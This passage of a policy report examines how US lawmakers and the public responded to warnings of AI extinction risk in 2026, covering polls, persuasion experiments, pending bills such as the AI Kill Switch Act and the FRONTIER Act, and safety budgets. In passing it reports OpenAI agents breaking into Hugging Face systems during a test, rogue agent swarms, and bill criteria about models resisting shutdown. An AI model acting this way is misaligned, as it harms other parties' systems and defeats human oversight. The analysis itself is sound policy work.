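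The reasons the researchers reported do not include extinction, though some of the 13 per cent who distrusted AI may have had it in mind. One of them wanted the technology "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. The survey took place before Coxon's warning, so it cannot show whether fear of extinction grew in the last weeks of the campaign.

Evidence about jobs is more anecdotal. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would end the careers they were just starting. He thought voters more broadly were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". This complaint is about losing control of one's own life, and would make sense even if AI never became more capable than people. Brendan Steinhauser, the safety campaigner, said that data centres stood for fears about jobs, livelihoods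 and energy prices.

Everyday worries therefore probably influenced far more votes than fear of extinction did, but the evidence is indirect, because none of these polls seems to have asked about extinction. The result still matters for how seriously politicians treat the risk. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", and politicians who believe this have a reason to act whatever the voters meant. But if the mandate comes from worries about noise, water and electricity bills, politicians can most easily satisfy it with rules about data centres. Johnson seems to have understood this in September, when he made time for a bill on data centres and energy costs but not for votes on AI safety.

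### Whether attention lasted

The alarm outlasted the campaign, at least among lawmakers who follow the subject, which suggests it was not only a campaign tactic. In November a bipartisan group in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, lead it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its members plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. They also want to preserve American leadership, so the caucus is not committed to putting safety first. It attracted about a quarter as many people as Liccardo's letter, perhaps because joining a caucus takes more effort than signing a letter.

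*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published on 19 November, counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress, about 30 per cent of the total, who have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Some of the increase from the 14 concerned members found at the start of the year is surely real, but Amram's standard covers catastrophic risk and not only existential risk, and he was counting a Congress with many new members. Claude did the first grading, and Amram checked the senators' grades more thoroughly than the representatives'.

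By then lawmakers' attention was also on a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China. It produced a bipartisan push for new inquiries and tighter export controls, with hearings due in early December. Incoming committee leaders opposed proposals for a special committee on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. Sanders gave his speech on the future of the human race the next day.

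Wiblin doubts that the support gained in the autumn is enough to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or winning that many votes without him, would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation.

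## Experiments on what persuades lawmakers and the public

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a warning about human extinction changed what a lawmaker did. In the largest experiment on legislators, stories about AI raised responses to an email by about a third, but the example stories were about China and a wrongful arrest, not extinction. In tests on the public, headlines about extinction made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause it, without clearly reducing their concern about present harms. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can persuade people who are unmoved by warnings from company heads.

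### What random assignment adds

An experiment can separate causes that overlapped in the events of 2026, because chance decides who hears what.

1. Researchers take a group of people, say 1,000 legislators, and use a random draw to send half of them a warning about AI and the other half a message without one.
2. The draw puts roughly as many worried people, Democrats and former programmers in one half as in the other. It also tends to balance things the researchers never thought to ask about.
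3. The researchers measure the same outcome in both halves, such as how many legislators reply.
4. If 80 reply in the first half and 50 in the second, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the warning probably caused it.

ControlAI made no such draw, so the share of lawmakers who signed after its briefings can't show how many the briefings persuaded.

### Emails to state legislators

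In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. The control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics.

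The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control email, facts raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. (In a later article for general readers, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), they put the effect of stories at 30 per cent.)

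These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make the effects sound larger than they are. If, for example, 5 per cent of the offices that got the control email engaged, the share would be 6.4 per cent for facts and 6.7 per cent for stories, a difference of three offices in every thousand. Schiff and Schiff sensibly conclude only that stories worked as well as facts. Legislators also responded equally to competition and to ethics, whichever party they belonged to.

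Offices in states with little experience of AI policy were more responsive than others. This fits ControlAI's impression that many lawmakers will listen because they have not yet formed a view. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, perhaps because their staff had more time to read the email.

But an office that clicks on a link is still far from sponsoring a bill. An aide may read the fact sheet and never mention it to the legislator, and a legislator who attends the webinar may decide that schools matter more. To sponsor a bill, she has to find allies, use staff time and perhaps annoy a donor. Offices that clicked only because the email told a story are probably less likely than the other respondents to go any further. Clicking does not reach even step 1 on the scale of recognition, because the legislator has not said anything about the risk.

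### Headlines about extinction

Critics often object that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

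Each person was randomly assigned to see five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none at all. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. The table gives the average effect of seeing the existential-risk headlines, compared with seeing none.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
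|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

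Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. Only the results marked † remained significant after they adjusted for this.

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by about half to two-thirds as much, so part of the effect may come from reading that AI is powerful, whatever it might do. The question also combined two beliefs by asking how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so somebody at either step 2 or step 3 on the scale could have given a high rating.

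The experiments gave little support to the theory that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. The one substantial fall, in the perceived impact of present harms, narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment and did not recur in the larger third one. Respondents still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. But the experiments measured worry, and people can worry about several harms at once more easily than a legislature with little time can address them, so extinction could still crowd out other AI harms there.

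More strangely, people rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about the same as that of present harms. Perhaps many of them did not picture what extinction would involve. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, so the effect of the headlines could have lasted for months or worn off within hours.

### Longer arguments and replies to them

A longer text can change some opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions of AI's effect had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the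 ratio was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

The same readers did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, the belief closest to the argument for existential risk. Hou and colleagues assigned the texts at random, but they measured this text's effect by comparing its readers' answers before and after, without a comparison group. The questions on control and safety testing were also worded differently in the two surveys, which could explain part of any change.

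In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, the other 718 participants read neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, for example as a system that "thinks". The wording made little difference. The researchers suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style.

A live event seemed to have a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. These estimates were conditional on AI development continuing unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could give a high estimate and still be fairly hopeful.

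Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Sixty per cent of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, a fifth lowered their estimates and none raised them. Most legislators are newcomers too, but the result may not apply to them, because few would attend an evening talk on existential risk and this audience's estimates started at 50 per cent. Everyone attended the same event, so there was no control group. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speakers wanted.

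In an AI Impacts survey of about 570 people, reading arguments for the risk raised the stated chance of existential catastrophe by an average of only 1.3 per cent, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary. Even if this means percentage points, it is far smaller than the 20-point rise at Harvard. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. This is closer to a lawmaker's situation, since both campaigners and industry lobbyists may brief her. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so small differences between stated probabilities may mean little.

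In a test on 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about AI increased their estimate of the danger most, but a hopeful one increased their support for regulation more, partly because it made them think regulation would work.

### Company heads, incidents and everyday worries

The consultancy Engagious happened to test messages both before and after the news about Hugging Face. It held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, and recorded their reactions with dials as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the script changed.

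In July, Engagious tested a script that said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the consultancy replaced that appeal with an account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which gave an example of a danger that had sounded like fearmongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. Senator Ted Cruz's behaviour fits this pattern, since he heard Musk's estimate of the odds of disaster a year before he sounded alarmed in public.

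Still, participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, and Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For the August script, for instance, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people "dumber". The groups also met before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and conservatives who distrust a billionaire talking about his own product might listen to a researcher who gives up his shares.

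People in the July groups supported all six policies they heard about, including safety tests and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is direct evidence that people can support regulation for reasons other than fear of extinction.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives another reason to doubt that company heads are the best messengers. Americans said they trusted sources including university and non-profit researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists for guidance on AI safety, while one in five trusted nobody. This suggests that Geoffrey Hinton would persuade more people than Altman, but people who say they trust professors may not change their minds after hearing one.

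Extinction is also a weak message for persuading the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them sign a petition or contact their representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages drawn at random from 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but their results place it fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

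Their conclusion is more credible because they take existential risk seriously themselves and would presumably have liked the message to work. But respondents ranked the messages against one another, so a message that came last could still have persuaded some of them. Nobody checked whether respondents signed or wrote anything. The test also ran nine months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, when extinction was easier to dismiss as fiction.

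### Experiments still to run

Of the four explanations for the alarm of September 2026, recent incidents have the most experimental support, although that support comes from focus groups without random assignment. The others are largely untested. Nobody seems to have randomly varied whether an extinction warning comes from a current employee, one who has resigned, a professor or a politician, or tested whether "10 per cent" alarms people more than "one in a thousand". None of these studies simulated seeing the same online thread repeatedly for a week, and researchers cannot assign elections at random.

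The most informative experiment would measure what legislators do after a briefing. Outside AI, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from others and group discussion affect legislators' positions. Researchers could brief a random half of 400 state legislators on AI risk, and brief the rest at the end of the session. They would then count how many in each group sponsored or voted for a bill on controlling advanced AI.

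Suppose 10 per cent of the waiting group sponsored one and 20 per cent of the briefed group did. The standard error of that difference, meaning the typical size of a gap due to luck, would be:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The 10-point gap would be nearly three times the standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 50 legislators in each group, the standard error would double to 7 points and the same gap would be weak evidence. Researchers could also randomly assign briefings to open with either the 2023 extinction statement or the Hugging Face incident, though they would need more legislators to compare the two reliably. Running the experiment across many states would also help, because briefed legislators talk to their colleagues, and the briefing would look less effective than it is if the waiting group had already heard the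 argument.

No comparable test of how investors react to AI risk disclosures seems to exist. Researchers could give fund managers the prospectus of an invented AI company, with a passage on existential risk in half the copies, and ask them to divide real money between its shares and other investments. They should also ask how likely the managers think a catastrophe is, because a warning may make the company look powerful as well as dangerous. A third version could describe equally capable models without mentioning the danger. If managers invested less after reading the warning than after reading this version, the danger itself would have deterred them.

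## Laws and budgets as a test of priority

By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed none of the five main proposals for controlling the most capable AI models. California and the European Union have binding rules, but these cover disasters far smaller than extinction and predate the alarm of September 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spend as much on data centres and other assets in about an hour as Britain's AI Security Institute has in its budget for a year. Officials may not believe the danger is real, or they may believe it and still hesitate because of China, party politics and doubts about what would work. The low budgets are the best evidence that they give it little priority, since testing models is cheap and need not slow developers down.

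### Bills about losing control

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers take part in government testing | Not passed; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
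| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make companies keep a way to shut models down | Not passed; Lieu plans to keep pushing it |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans and audits, and allow emergency suspensions | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Klobuchar–Cruz effort | Klobuchar (Democrat), Cruz and Thune (Republicans) | Make developers show that they take reasonable care | Talks had stalled by late September |

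Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to introduce them again after 3 January 2027.

The first three address loss of control most directly, and the ban goes furthest. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

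The ban might cover more than superintelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, such as being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Companies already use models to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. The bill would ban existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, but if a model had to meet all of them, developers could argue for years about whether theirs did.

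The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused to take part or to hand over code, training data or model weights. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity", and would propose ways to prevent this, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a step towards preventing existential risk.

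Under the bill, a developer that took part in testing could release its model regardless of the results. The bill is mainly a way to collect evidence, which makes sense for senators who accept that the risk is possible but don't know how large it is. Its definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a chatbot that recommends a restaurant after its operator told it to discuss only insurance, because the chatbot behaved "contrary to its instruction".

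Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill a year before most of Congress paid attention. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they asked for a vote in September 2026, writing that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do to computer systems. They did not get a vote before the election recess.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models costing more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model and cut off its users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

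The bill's shutdown power would help with a model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers, but much less with one that had copied itself elsewhere, which is the case that matters most for existential risk. The bill also exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the shutdown power might not apply if the same thing happened again. Lawyers could argue that an incident no longer counts as testing once it affects another company's computers.

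### Bills about catastrophic harm

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the five proposals. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties grow with the size of the developer:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys it.
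2. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year.
3. A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also let a licensed outside organisation assess it continuously.

If that organisation decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days provisionally, or for 90 days after a formal finding. The power to stop internal use matters because an AI company could lose control of a model it has never released.

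The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an outside organisation judge whether a company's precautions are "acceptable". To meet that standard, a model's expected benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill sets no maximum for the chance of extinction, so a company could argue that a model likely to cure several cancers justified a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. Someone who ranked reducing existential risk above other aims would probably want a limit that no benefit could override.

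The Klobuchar–Cruz effort is harder to describe because the senators did not publish their draft. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators also discussed letting federal courts decide whether the government could block a model. Cruz had just called the warning that AI could kill everyone "scary stuff", but according to Semafor, he said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", by which he meant people using AI to make weapons. Semafor considered the bill the only viable option before 2027 at the time.

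On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

The texts differ in how much harm they require and in how they treat loss of control.

| Measure | How much harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | One of the listed causes; companies must report it even if nobody is hurt |
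| California's Senate Bill 53 | The same | One of the listed causes; companies must report it if it kills or injures someone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Enough for a shutdown order, whatever the harm |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No minimum | Counts as an "adverse AI incident" |
| Sanders–Casar ban | "disempowerment of humanity" | Central to the definition |
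| Klobuchar–Cruz effort | No published text | Absent from Cruz's description |
| EU AI Act | Risks to public health, safety, rights or "society as a whole", with no figure | In a recital and the code of practice, but not in the definition |

Any event that killed everyone would exceed a bill's threshold of 50 people, and a court can apply a low number more easily than it can judge whether humanity is in danger. The low threshold therefore does not show that legislators dismiss extinction. The explicit mentions of control are better evidence of legislators' concerns, because a legislator worried only about terrorists would not need them.

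Proposals after September addressed the argument for existential risk more directly. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Crowell & Moring say Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Both proposals are still plans, and Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes.

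### Rules already in place

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company the size of Anthropic, so the law depends mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay out of court.

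New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 315. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing such rules, though Trahan's new version would override only weaker state rules.

The sponsors of all three state laws doubt that laws will be enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked companies to agree among themselves to slow down, because AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". Bores is one of the few politicians who have taken the risk seriously to their own political disadvantage, since the industry spent heavily to keep him out of Congress.

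The European Union has stronger penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. But few of the affected companies are based in the EU, so European governments give up less by adopting these rules than the US government would by adopting similar ones.

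The main result of the September alarm in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, gave up almost nothing by signing.

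His administration had already taken a more drastic step on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off until 1 July, Tom's Hardware reported. The government was therefore willing to disrupt a leading AI company's business for almost three weeks over cybersecurity.

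Congress has moved faster on other AI problems than on the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law, a 2025 act against publishing sexual images without consent. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Congress has held no comparable vote on a bill about losing control of AI.

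### The votes needed to override a veto

Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. He has also said he favours kill switches, according to Hindustan Times, so he might accept a narrow bill. If he vetoes one, the incoming Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote in each house.

| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
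| Pass most bills in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | At least 259 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

Winning the votes of four Republican senators seems attainable, since Hawley and Cruz have both worked on bills. Overriding a veto is much harder. Even if all 42 senators and 120 representatives whom Amram counted as taking catastrophic risk seriously voted for the same bill, an override would need 25 more senators and 170 more representatives.

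*The Congress that could decide AI*, by Wiblin, describes several ways Congress could act despite the threat of a presidential veto. It could start with measures popular enough in both parties to survive a veto, possibly including incident reporting. It could also add funding for the government's AI testing institute to a bill that presidents find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they consider dangerous, and committees could make company staff answer questions under oath. Wiblin thinks these steps would help but would not slow the race to superintelligence, and he considers slowing it the minimum needed.

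The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the veto because it favours narrow bills. It mainly fears that a president with the power to shut down models would use it against companies he dislikes, so it wants a judge to approve any shutdown. The fear is reasonable after the administration's fight with Anthropic. It could also trouble someone who takes extinction very seriously, because an emergency power is of little use if the official who holds it thinks the emergency is a hoax.

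### What governments spend on AI safety

Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year, or about £1 per person in the country. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024, about 3 cents per person. The Trump administration later renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Wiblin still listed "proper funding" for it as a goal in November 2026. A bill to give the centre legal authority presents it mainly as a way to keep America ahead (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

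The four largest companies have combined capital expenditure of about $750 billion a year, or $86 million an hour. They spend the equivalent of the British institute's yearly budget in about an hour and the American institute's in seven minutes.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. Data centres are expensive and mostly serve ordinary customers, whereas a testing institute mainly needs skilled staff. AI companies also employ safety researchers, and governments may do secret AI work that appears in neither budget. A law can also force companies to spend far more on safety than the government does. But even if the real total were ten times the two public budgets combined, it would be about $1 billion, or half a day of the companies' capital spending.

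### How much it might be worth spending

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University asked what a sensible budget would be in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started with what people already pay to avoid dying. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in pay to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million together to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical American figure. The calculation is then:

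worth paying = reduction in the chance of death × value of a statistical life

Removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), more than a year of American economic output per head (about $90,000). The next table shows such payments spread over ten years, with dollar totals based on a population of 342 million Americans.

| Risk that spending could remove | Worth per person | Share of GDP each year | US total each year |
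|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.1% | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 1.1% | $340 billion |
| 1% | $100,000 | 11% | $3.4 trillion |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume complete success. Jones's full model also accounts for how effective the spending is. It assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so society should stop when the next dollar buys too little safety. It also assumes that people need their remaining money more as they give up more of it. Jones found that, for a wide range of assumptions, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year would be worthwhile, even if people cared nothing for future generations. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity to address a death risk of about 0.3 per cent.

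Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $9,000. By the simple formula, this would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. The American institute's $10 million a year comes to 29 cents per person over ten years. That would be the right amount only if the institute could lower the chance of extinction by at most about one in 34 million.

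The argument is weakest on how much the money would achieve. During the pandemic people knew that staying at home would slow the disease, but nobody knows how to turn $300 billion a year into an AI system that stays under control. If extra money would achieve nothing, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the danger. There are probably too few qualified researchers to use such a sum soon, though this hardly justifies a budget of $10 million.

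Spending to reduce the risk also need not come from a government budget. Jones counted economic activity lost during the pandemic as spending, so activity lost to a slowdown in AI would count too. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks may therefore be a larger contribution than anything in the American institute's accounts.

### Disbelief or obstacles

The president's disbelief alone explains much of the lack of legislation. If Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, he has no reason to sign a law to address it, and other politicians have less reason to spend time on a bill he would veto. Most members of Congress have also never said they take the risk seriously.

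Some legislators clearly take existential risk from superintelligence seriously, but they face obstacles, including rivalry with China. Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters that Congress could restrain the worst threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". That condition rules out anything that would slow American companies much.

Suppose a senator thinks that the race carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction, and that slowing American companies alone would lower it only to 4.5 per cent because Chinese companies would carry on. By Jones's arithmetic, that reduction is worth $50,000 to each American, so she would have to value America's lead very highly to reject the slowdown for its sake. She should also strongly favour an agreement that binds both countries.

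Party division is another obstacle, though AI safety splits the parties less neatly than most issues do. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill within hours of its release in June as part of a larger package. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Public opinion is a much smaller barrier. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down.

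Legislators also disagree about the remedy. Proposals for bans, audits and off switches are based on different ideas of what will go wrong, and none is certain to stop a superintelligent system. This may explain why *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what to do even as pressure for action grew.

These obstacles explain the lack of strong laws much better than they explain the small budgets. Funding a testing institute would not give China the lead in AI, and Congress can do it without choosing between a ban and an audit. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and feared every stronger measure would still have good reason to pay for research into it. Party division in Washington also can't explain why Britain has not passed the binding rules that its Labour government promised, since that government has a large majority and no president can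 veto its bills.

Some of the delay is ordinary, because many lawmakers became alarmed only in September 2026 and Congress sets budgets months in advance. A large increase for the American institute in 2027 would suggest that officials had lacked time rather than conviction. If Congress leaves the budget near $10 million after a year of hearings, fear of China will be a weak justification.
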